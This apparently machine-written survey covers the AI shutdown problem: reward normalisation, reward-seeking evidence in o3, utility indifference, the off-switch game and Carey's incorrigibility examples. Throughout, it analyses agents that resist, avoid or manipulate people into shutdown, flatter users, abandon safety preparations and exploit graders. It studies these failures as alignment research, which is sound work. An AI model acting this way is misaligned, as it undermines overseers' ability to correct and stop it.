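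The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and a half-trained agent may be far from it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and the agent's value estimates start at 0. An engineer could cancel this penalty during the episode with a constant potential of −100, but the final potential must be 0, so the last step brings an extra 100. This leaves the best policy unchanged, although the agent will place a high value on the first ending it reaches. Müller and Kudenko warn that such large terms can make an agent concentrate on reaching any ending, or steer it away from every ending, including the goal.

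### Why many training algorithms cancel the shift

Many algorithms train on advantages instead of raw rewards. An advantage measures how much better an action or a run turned out than some baseline. Burda and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, similarly rescales the scores of whole attempts. The model tries the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the spread.

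Suppose three attempts have returns of 3, 5 and 10. The mean is 6, and the returns differ from it by −3, −1 and 4. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of about 2.94 gives advantages of −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. If a designer subtracts 10 from each return, the returns become −7, −5 and 0 and the mean becomes −4, but the differences are still −3, −1 and 4. The advantages are therefore the same, and the model trains exactly as before. Doubling the returns also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the differences and the standard deviation both double.

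A designer who moves a grader's scale from 0–10 to −10–0 to make rewards negative may therefore have no effect on training. The sign matters again if the shift misses an attempt in the group. For example, the model might shut down in a fourth attempt and get 0. Before the shift, 0 is the lowest score in the group, so training discourages shutdown. If the designer subtracts 11 from the other three scores but leaves the shutdown score at 0, it becomes the highest, and training encourages shutdown.

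A penalty for each step still affects training after rewards are normalised, because longer runs lose more. Suppose two runs each earn 12 before a penalty of 1 per step. A run of 2 steps ends with 10 and a run of 10 steps ends with 2. Their normalised advantages are +1 and −1, so training favours the short run. If both runs had the same length, the penalty would cancel out.

When nothing else separates the runs, dividing by the spread makes a tiny penalty train the model as strongly as a large one. If the penalty is only 0.01 per step, the two runs score 11.98 and 11.90, but their advantages are still +1 and −1.

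When training normalizes rewards by the mean and standard deviation of a group of attempts, a small error in the shutdown reward can matter as much as a large one. If two attempts finish with a reward of 10 and a third is shut down with a reward of 5, their advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Raising the shutdown reward to 9.9 leaves all three the same, so a shortfall of 0.1 trains against shutdown as strongly as a shortfall of 5. At exactly 10 the advantages are all zero, and at 10.1 training favors shutdown just as strongly. In practice, attempts also differ in how well the work went, which increases the spread and reduces the effect of a small error. But a designer who wants the agent to be indifferent to shutdown can't assume that a nearly correct reward will come close to achieving that.

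### Whether a trained agent wants reward

All of this concerns which behaviour training strengthens. Comparing V with D to predict what an agent will do about an off switch also assumes that the trained agent acts to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that this follows, arguing that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward.

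Turner describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computation in a network led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and throw it away. Because the robot was not processing the reward button, it has no trained tendency to press it, even after learning what the button does, and pressing it might even damage the robot's concern for tidiness. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward, since Hutter defined it that way, but sees no reason to think real training approaches AIXI. Theorems that guarantee the best policy assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

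Training selects for high reward, but the agents it produces may not pursue reward, because training also favors agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies it, such as tidy rooms. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that reward doesn't always match the task in practice, because graders make mistakes. When they do, a policy of doing whatever will score well earns more reward than a policy of doing the task, so training should gradually favour the first policy in any system that understands its situation. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thought the outcome depended on what the agent had tried. If reward and task success coincide in its early experience, it may come to value the task, and a capable agent could then avoid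 the experiences that would change what it values. Christiano objected that this requires reward to match the task perfectly, which it rarely does.

Turner's essay also covers only certain training algorithms, and Turner acknowledges in it not having analysed training that starts from a language model. That gap matters more now. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests, so it can reason about the grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it increases reward.

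Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that this happens. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, the two are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

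| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with versions that others had trained to cheat on their tasks. On average, the original model shifted 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the cheating versions shifted 86.

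These results count against the view that reward only builds habits related to the task. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model could also please a grader to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. They also don't show that models seek reward everywhere. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that unconditional reward-seeking poorly explains how the same models behave in everyday use.

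The dispute affects every proposal that sets a shutdown preference through reward. When Raf, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested a button that kills an AI but gives it all the reward it expected to earn, the researcher Quintin Pope replied that this assumes the AI is internally trying to maximise its future reward. If it isn't, the reward gives it no reason to accept the button. Conitzer, whose proposal makes shutdown an AI's main goal, concedes that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but doesn't outside the situations people evaluated.

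If Turner is right, D affects an agent only through the shutdowns it experiences in training. An agent that is never shut down in training would learn nothing from D, however carefully designers calculate it. A robot that learned to fall into pits because each step gave it a negative reward may still ignore an off switch on the wall. Designers would have to train the agent on many kinds of shutdown and hope that the behaviour carries over to new ones.

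If trained agents pursue reward, the comparison between V and D applies to what the agent believes V and D to be. The o3 snapshots changed their behaviour because documents changed their beliefs about the grader, although the grader itself stayed the same. An agent that accepts shutdown because it expects a reward might stop accepting it once it concludes that nobody is scoring it any more, which is usually true after deployment.

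Training could also give an agent a goal close to reward that makes it respond differently to shutdown. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs that want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Rewarding such an agent for shutting down would be useless if shutdown also ended its deployment. The agent might still accept every shutdown in training if it expected that to get it deployed.

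## Utility indifference: paying an agent exactly what shutdown costs it

Utility indifference keeps an agent's shutdown reward D equal to its continuation value V by adjusting D whenever V changes. When people shut the agent down, it receives a compensatory reward equal to what it would have gained by continuing. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the method in 2010, and researchers have revised it several times since.

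### From a detonator to a change of goals

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose goals its makers don't fully understand. As a safeguard, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to do so, because seizing the detonator would make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail.

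Armstrong produces this indifference by linking the explosives to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, so that they go off when X = 1, and by changing the AI's utility function. Worlds where X = 0 keep their old utility. For worlds where X = 1, the new function subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the X = 0 worlds with the same history. If the AI expects a utility of 10 when X = 0 and 2 when X = 1, it gets an extra 8 when X = 1. It now expects 10 either way, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before X don't depend on how likely the explosion is.

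The makers must be able to edit the AI's utility function, but they don't need to understand it or know what a betrayal would look like, because the correction is the difference between two of the AI's own expected utilities.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss because the AI might work out in advance how a coin will land. If the AI became certain that X = 0 was impossible, calculating the correction would require averaging over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

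*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts the idea to agents that learn new goals. One example is an agent that gives equal weight to baking cakes and causing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It expects its programmers to say cake if it asks them which is right. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. An extra reward of 0.5 for changing its goal would remove its reason to avoid asking.

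An indifferent agent pursues its old goal until it is given a new one, which in the case of shutdown is to stop. It then pursues the new goal, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

### Calculating the payment

Soares, Armstrong and colleagues apply the method to their shutdown-button model. The agent has a normal goal, which scores the outcome if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, which scores it if somebody does. The shutdown goal gives the agent a reason to stop properly after a press, for example by bringing machinery to a safe halt.

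V is the value that the agent expects from its normal goal if nobody presses, S is the value it expects from its shutdown goal if somebody does, and C is the compensatory reward. If the probability of a press is p, the agent's expected value is

p(S + C) + (1 − p)V

The designers set C to V − S, which gives

p(S + V − S) + (1 − p)V = pV + (1 − p)V = V

The agent's expected reward no longer depends on p, the probability of a press. If V is 10 and S is 2, then C is 8, and the agent expects 10 whether p is 10% or 90%. The shutdown reward D is the total the agent receives on shutdown, S + C, which now equals V by construction.

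When the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives a bonus of V and a penalty of S. The bonus makes up for the lost work, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press. The penalty cancels what the agent gains from its shutdown goal, so it has no reason to cause the press.

Both V and S depend on what the agent does before the press, so C changes with them. If V rises from 10 to 50 while S stays at 2, C rises from 8 to 48. After the press, the agent receives the same C whatever it does, so it does what scores best under the shutdown goal, which is to shut down.

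Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up any value under its normal goal to change the probability that someone presses the shutdown button. Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it had only its normal goal and were certain that nobody would press the button. This false certainty causes most of the method's failures.

### What a wrong payment does

If the payment is always too high by an amount e, the agent's expected value is V + pe, and p matters again. An underpayment makes e negative. In the example:

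| Payment C | Expected value at p = 20% | Expected value at p = 60% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 9.9 | 9.7 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.3 | +0.2 |

With a shutdown reward of 8.5, the agent gets 0.5 more if the button is pressed than if it isn't. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 of normal value to turn an impossible press into a certain one, or 0.2 to raise the chance from 20% to 60%. With a reward of 7.5, it would give up the same amounts to make the same changes in reverse.

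A small error in the payment is harmless if manipulating people takes more reward than the agent would gain from it. Suppose the agent has to give up at least 0.3 to raise the chance that someone presses the button from 20% to 60%. An agent with a payment of 8.5 would not do this, because it would gain only 0.2. Soares and colleagues point out that the payment has to be more accurate as manipulation gets easier, so more capable agents need more exact payments.

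Designers who can't match the shutdown reward exactly to what the agent would lose might prefer to set it slightly too high. This would satisfy Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, in which agents may encourage shutdown requests but may not prevent them. However, the agent might then do harm to get its shutdown button pressed.

Designers could also let the agent estimate how much compensation it needs. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) says that the calculation should use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because the agent acts on what it believes. Raf's button did this by giving the AI a reward equal to its own estimate of its future reward. Raf didn't see why this would be hard to balance, since many reinforcement learning systems already store that estimate as a number.

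One reader asked whether the AI would press the button itself. Raf answered that it would be exactly indifferent, so its behaviour was not well defined. If designers gave it slightly less reward for shutdown to discourage this, it might kill someone to stop them pressing the button and gain the tiny difference. Another reader, Victor Novikov, noted that an AI may care about what happens in the world after its destruction, in which case the reward would not make it indifferent, and suggested giving the AI the estimated reward and then fixing all later reward at zero.

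A third reader, Michael Soareverix, worried that the AI might attack people so that they would rush to shut it down. An exactly indifferent AI gains nothing from being shut down, so it has no reason to attack people to bring that about. But it also loses nothing, so the prospect of shutdown wouldn't deter it from attacking them for some other reason.

Basing the shutdown reward on the agent's learned estimate of its future reward could also interfere with learning. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 12 from work that brings 10. Experience would normally lower the estimate to 10, but each press of Raf's button gives the agent 12, which seems to confirm the mistake. The agent could even learn to get itself shut down in the situations where it most overestimates its future reward.

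### Pressing the button after bad luck

The agent can also exploit a payment that is exactly right by Soares and colleagues' formula. In their example, the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, V, the expected value if the shutdown button isn't pressed, is 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so V is 10, and the payment raises the value of the tails case to 10 as well.

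The agent therefore builds the arm and gets itself shut down half the time, although the arm has no effect on the coin. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it. More generally, an agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

*Corrigibility* came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which still treats this failure as a central obstacle. In an account reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI researchers argue that an agent that acts as if the shutdown button can't be pressed has a reason to terrify its user into pressing it after every setback. If every setback led to a press, the agent would conclude that setbacks couldn't happen, because it assumes that presses can't.

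Designers can fix this particular failure by calculating the compensation from everything that has happened by the time of the press. The original compensation depends on what the agent did but not on how the coin landed, so an agent that sees tails receives the same compensation as one that sees heads. With the fix, an agent that sees tails gets nothing for lost work, because it had none to lose. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate their compensation this way.

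The short note *indifference utility functions* instead assumes a small chance that someone presses the button but the agent's goal fails to change, and bases the bonus on what the agent would achieve in those cases. If the arm presses the button only on tails, the coin landed tails in all of those cases, so the bonus is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

### Armstrong and O'Rourke's three aims

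Armstrong and O'Rourke separate three aims that earlier work had grouped as indifference. They illustrate the aims with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to customers old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar and serves customers who have wristbands.

Half the customers are adults, and the robot can judge a customer's age correctly from appearance two-thirds of the time. It loses 1 if it asks for ID. Humans check 1% of customers, correct any mistakes they find and take 1 from the robot for each. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

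If the robot were rewarded only for the door job, it would give wristbands to everyone who looked old enough, and if only for the bar job, it would serve exactly the people with wristbands. When rewarded for both, it gives everyone a wristband, because the extra drinks are worth far more than the occasional penalty. This brings an average total reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

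The first aim is **event-dependent rewards**, which vary with an event without giving the agent a reason to cause it. The designers could base the reward for each drink on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. That depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change.

The second is **effective disbelief**, where the agent acts as if some event will never happen. Designers achieve this by giving a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so that the agent's choices affect its reward only when the event doesn't occur. If the robot always got 0 for customers whom humans didn't check, it would act as if humans checked everyone, and would hand out wristbands honestly. The method works only if the agent can't affect the event's probability, so it doesn't suit a shutdown button that the agent could block.

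The third is **seamless transition**, where the agent pursues one reward until a change and another afterwards, without preparing for the change. When the change happens, the agent receives a compensating reward equal to the best value it could still have achieved under the old reward, minus the value it expects under the new one. The robot expects a reward of 1 at the bar for each customer with a wristband, so the compensating reward is 1 lower for each. Extra wristbands then gain it nothing, and it goes back to judging customers by how old they look.

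Seamless transition is the construction that applies to shutdown. The old reward is for normal work, the new one is for shutting down properly, and the compensatory reward is V − S, as before. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, suggests viewing all the indifference results as compensatory rewards equal to the difference between two expected values.

The same correction can stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. Suppose operators keep stopping a robot in one corridor and making it turn back. The Sarsa algorithm, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, would assign the corridor a low value, and the robot might learn to avoid it.

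Armstrong and O'Rourke add an extra reward equal to the learning rate times the discount factor times the difference in value between the action the robot intended and the one it took. If the intended action is worth 10, the action taken is worth 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the extra reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72. Another algorithm, Q-learning, doesn't need the extra reward because it always learns from the best next action available.

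Orseau and Armstrong developed this approach in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent that knows about its off switch doesn't meet this requirement.

### No reason to prepare, or to protect the button

Even with exact payments, an indifferent agent won't spend anything on preparing for shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose that writing this feature costs 0.1 of normal value, and that leaving it out would be disastrous in a shutdown:

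| Choice | Normal value V | Shutdown value S | Payment C | Agent's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the safe halt | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Leave it out | 10.1 | −50 | 60.1 | 10.1 |

The agent leaves it out, because the payment fully offsets the severe penalty that the shutdown goal assigns to machinery that keeps running. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the cost of preparing and however bad the shutdown would be. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

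The agent treats its button the same way. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, requires an AI to want to keep such a button working, but the compensating reward gives the agent no reason to. If the button's cable frays, the agent won't repair it if doing so would reduce its reward by 0.01. It will also take a component from the button if that would speed up its work slightly.

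The payment scheme is no safer. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward from its own program. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full shutdown value, so that the agent does a little better by keeping the scheme. If the designers subtract 99% of S, the payment in the running example becomes 10 − 1.98 = 8.02. For an agent with a shutdown button, this overpayment of 0.02 makes the scheme somewhat more stable but gives the agent a slight reason to cause a press. If S were negative, the same change would produce an underpayment.

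Armstrong had been more hopeful in 2010. He expected that an indifferent AI that rewrote itself would choose another indifferent utility function unless it had a special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up indifferent AIs. But he warned that this expectation might be wrong, and that the AI might undermine the arrangement in other ways.

The same problem applies to subagents. An indifferent agent that builds a helper will include a shutdown button only if doing so doesn't reduce its own utility. Both Raf and Novikov raised this problem with Raf's button, and another commenter added that if an agent can easily create other agents, shutting down the first one doesn't remove the danger.

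Soares and colleagues trace the difficulty to a conflict between two of their requirements. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, but it should also make sure that whatever it builds will obey the button. An agent with only the normal goal would never spend resources on making its creations obey, so an agent that behaves exactly like it won't either. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else doesn't work, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

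Nayebi gives the agent a separate reason to protect the button. One of the design's five scores can be 1 while the button works and 0 when it doesn't, and this score takes strict priority over the task. The agent would then give up any amount of task value to keep the button working. That solves the frayed-cable problem, but the strict priority may bring back the endless checking.

### When indifference does produce obedience

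Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when utility indifference would keep a person in control. They call a person vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, leaving the agent on would be worse for them than shutting it down. They prove that an indifferent agent with a large enough penalty for failing to stop will obey the shutdown requests it actually receives, and leave the person vigilant, under four conditions:

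- Pursuing the normal goal, on the assumption that no request will come, always leaves the person vigilant.
- Whatever the agent does in that pursuit, it can still shut down afterwards, along with any subagents.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person will request shutdown and some chance that they won't.
- Shutting the agent down never leaves the person below a neutral level of wellbeing.

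The heavy machinery example violates the second condition, because once the agent has left out the safe halt, it can no longer shut everything down. The last condition deals with agents that make themselves indispensable. If an agent runs the electricity network so that switching it off would cause a blackout, even a vigilant person may decide to leave it on. The theorem assumes that this situation never arises, but doesn't make the agent avoid it.

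Under causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016, the second condition is much weaker and requires only that some obedient course of action exists. The agent adds its scores from two hypothetical worlds, one in which someone outside its influence presses the button and one in which nobody does. Writing the safe halt then scores 10 + 2 = 12, while leaving it out scores 10.1 − 50 = −39.9, so the agent writes it. The agent also no longer favors the mechanical arm, because in the world where nobody presses, the coin still lands tails half the time.

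Both methods still depend on the first condition, and Carey and Everitt give an example where it fails. A person is equally likely to want an AI on or off. The AI can manipulate the person and gets a small reward for doing so under its normal goal. A manipulated person who wants the AI off fails half the time to ask for shutdown. Under either method, the AI manipulates the person and then obeys whatever instruction it gets.

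Suppose leaving the AI on is worth 1 to a person who wants it on and −4 to one who wants it off. Without manipulation, the AI runs only when the person wants it to, and they gain 0.5 on average. With manipulation, it also runs in the quarter of cases where they want it off but don't ask, and the average falls to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 they would get by shutting it down at the start.

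The AI in this example manipulates the person because manipulation earns reward under its normal goal, not to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt's main illustration elsewhere is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might flatter its users because flattery keeps them talking, and the flattery could also make them worse at judging when to switch it off. A payment on shutdown would not discourage the flattery, because the chatbot earns its reward from the conversation itself.

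Carey and Everitt's algorithm rules out any course of action that leaves the person less than vigilant. Applying it directly would require knowing the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch.

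## Shutdown payments and deference when the agent's model is wrong

Under utility indifference, designers compensate an agent for the utility it would lose by obeying a shutdown order. An agent that is unsure what people want can also treat the order as evidence about their wishes, because people tend to switch a machine off when it is about to do something they don't want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that such an agent can have a reason not to disable its off switch even if it gets no reward for shutting down.

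### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a person. The robot's goal is to get the person as much value as possible, but only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which brings U. It can switch itself off, which brings 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

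*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

- Booking at once is worth 10 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 18. Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average.

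Asking beats booking by 8 because it avoids the bad bookings, which make up 40% of cases and cost 20 on average.

The shutdown reward D is 0 throughout. The continuation value V is 10 before Alice answers. If she refuses, V falls to −20, which is below D, so Rob prefers to stop. The designers don't have to adjust either number.

This works only if the person's order depends on what they want. If Alice said yes at random 60% of the time, asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once, which is worth 10 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike.

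They prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A confident robot gains less from waiting. For example, if Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

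People also make mistakes, especially when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person approve an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means a more erratic person. Suppose the booking is worth 30 with probability 60% and −20 with probability 40%, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. At a β of 20, Alice approves the good booking 82% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, so asking is worth about 12.6 and Rob asks. At a β of 40, she approves them 68% and 38% of the time, so asking is worth about 9.2 and Rob books without asking.

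If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. A robot that is nearly certain (small σ) and faces an erratic person (small s) therefore doesn't wait. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

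A robot made as unsure as possible would choose badly, so designers can't fix the problem that way. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also warn that their game assumes the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn her taste in hotels by reading her email, it might disable the switch, read the email and then decide for itself.

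### A sign error in the reward function

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure about U, but it is right about how its evidence bears on U. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's reward function from the person's behaviour.)

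Carey's agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences, and only the person knows its value. It is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and gave the agent 2 + 52θ instead. An agent with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54 and doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. The person gives an order at each step, and the agent treats it as evidence about θ from someone who very rarely makes mistakes.

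The faulty agent learns nothing about θ from orders. Its formula ranks the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so it expects the same order in either case and treats any other order as a mistake. It still expects (2 + 54)/2 = 28 from the risky action, so it takes that action.

In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the person's average payoff by 2.5. The remaining cases raise it by at most 1.45, so even with the best possible orders the person averages −1.05 and would be better off without the agent.

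Carey then puts a shutdown button partway along the risky path and varies the payment for shutting down:

| Must the agent obey at the button? | Payment for shutdown | Detour round the button | Faulty agent | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | none | ignores the order | −1.05 at best |
| yes | 0 | none | stops | 0.9 |
| yes | 0 | free | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |
| yes | 100 | free | stops | 0 |
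| yes | what the agent expects at the button | costs 0.01 | stops | 0.9 |
| yes | what the agent expects at the button | gains 0.01 | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |

**With no payment**, an agent that is free to choose ignores the shutdown order, because it expects 28 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. Programmers can hard-wire it to obey, which works as long as the agent has to pass the button. The person orders the safe action every time and shuts down any agent that heads for the risky one. Correct agents then get 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can take a detour around the button without losing reward, a faulty agent will take it, since people occasionally press buttons by mistake. If it put the chance of a mistaken press at 0.3%, passing the button would lower its expected reward by 0.3% of 28, or about 0.08.

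A fixed shutdown payment of 100 leads both the faulty agent and the correct agent to go to the button and shut down, so the person gets nothing. The correct agent stops because it can earn at most 2 by working. A smaller payment can't stop only the faulty agent, because it must exceed 28 to attract that agent, and anything over 2 makes the correct agent quit. At 10, for example, the correct agent stops and the faulty one keeps working.

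**Utility indifference at the button.** The payment equals what the agent expects from carrying on once it has reached the button. That is about 28 for a faulty agent and no more than 2 for a correct one, so the correct agent has no reason to quit. But the payment doesn't cover anything the agent could have gained by avoiding the button. If a detour around the button lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, the faulty agent goes to the button and the person can stop it. If the detour raises the reward by 0.01, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's hardware, the faulty agent never reaches the button and the person can't prevent a loss of 50.

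Carey's alternative is to give the agent a reward equal to what it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, including what it would gain from the detour. The faulty agent then gets 28.01 whether it takes the detour or shuts down at the button, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the button. But because the two options are tied, nothing determines which it picks. Designers could tell the agent to let the person settle ties, but an agent rewarded this way faces a tie whenever it could shut down. It would need instructions each time, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy, and Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

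A wrong prior or discount rate can do the same damage as the sign error, and an agent that checks its own model may miss the mistake. Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and tests whether its model predicts them. Carey imagines an agent whose software treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always performs the worse one. Its predictions are perfect during the trial, but afterwards it picks the worse action every time. It therefore never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

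Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's rewards and beliefs contain large errors. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

### Misleading orders and unwelcome information

Deference can also fail when the agent's software has no bugs. Neth returns to the confident Rob, who values the booking at between −10 and 90, and supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. She might mumble, lie or be mistaken about what she likes. Asking is then worth

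0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε, the share of misleading answers, passes about 1.2%. The less confident Rob, whose values range from −40 to 60, would keep asking until ε reached about 31%.

Rob might still listen to Alice without obeying her. At an ε of 2%, a refusal leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. V has dropped a lot but remains above D, so Rob hears the refusal and books anyway. Neth uses this to distinguish listening from obeying, which the off-switch game treats as one, because an agent that values information has a reason to hear an order, but obeying it means giving up the option to overrule it.

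One reply is that an agent should ignore an order it has good reason to think is mistaken, as in the toddler example. Neth agrees when the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it is so hard for designers to write down the right reward function, and it is presumably just as hard to write down the right starting beliefs about human preferences. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent that is confident enough would carry out the plan without asking.

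Some agents may prefer not to receive the order. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to know, because the information might mislead it. An agent that doubts its own updating can have the same preference, and Neth thinks an advanced agent should have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

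### Putting obedience above every task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend the off-switch approach against criticisms like these and propose a different reward for shutdown. On computation, they argue that approximating uncertainty is much better than ignoring it. They simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave a robot 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that approximated their uncertainty made decisions close to the ideal ones. This answers the practical worry better than Neth's theoretical one, because a robot that defers when its estimates favour deferring is still not guaranteed to defer.

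Preferences are incomplete if they don't rank every pair of options. A person may be unable to compare two options, for example because one is cheaper and the other is kinder. If developers force the person to choose anyway, the answers may vary from one occasion to the next. The robot treats this variation as error, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare the options, and have the robot learn several utility functions for each person.

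For shutdown, they set these conditions:

- If the person has ordered shutdown, blocking it is always worse for the robot than complying.
- If the person has ordered the robot to stay on, causing a shutdown is always worse than complying.
- Preferences between tasks don't depend on the shutdown setting, nor the other way round.

Given some standard assumptions, the last condition means that the robot's utility is the sum of one number for being on or off and another for the task. A fixed number for being off can't meet the other two conditions. If tasks are worth between 0 and 10, the first condition requires being off to be worth over 10 more than being on, and the second requires the reverse. The number therefore has to depend on the person's order, with a bonus for whichever state they asked for. A bonus of 11 is enough for one task.

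A bonus that is large enough for one task isn't enough for several. A robot that could finish three tasks by ignoring an order might gain 30, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would erase the differences in value between tasks, because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 7.

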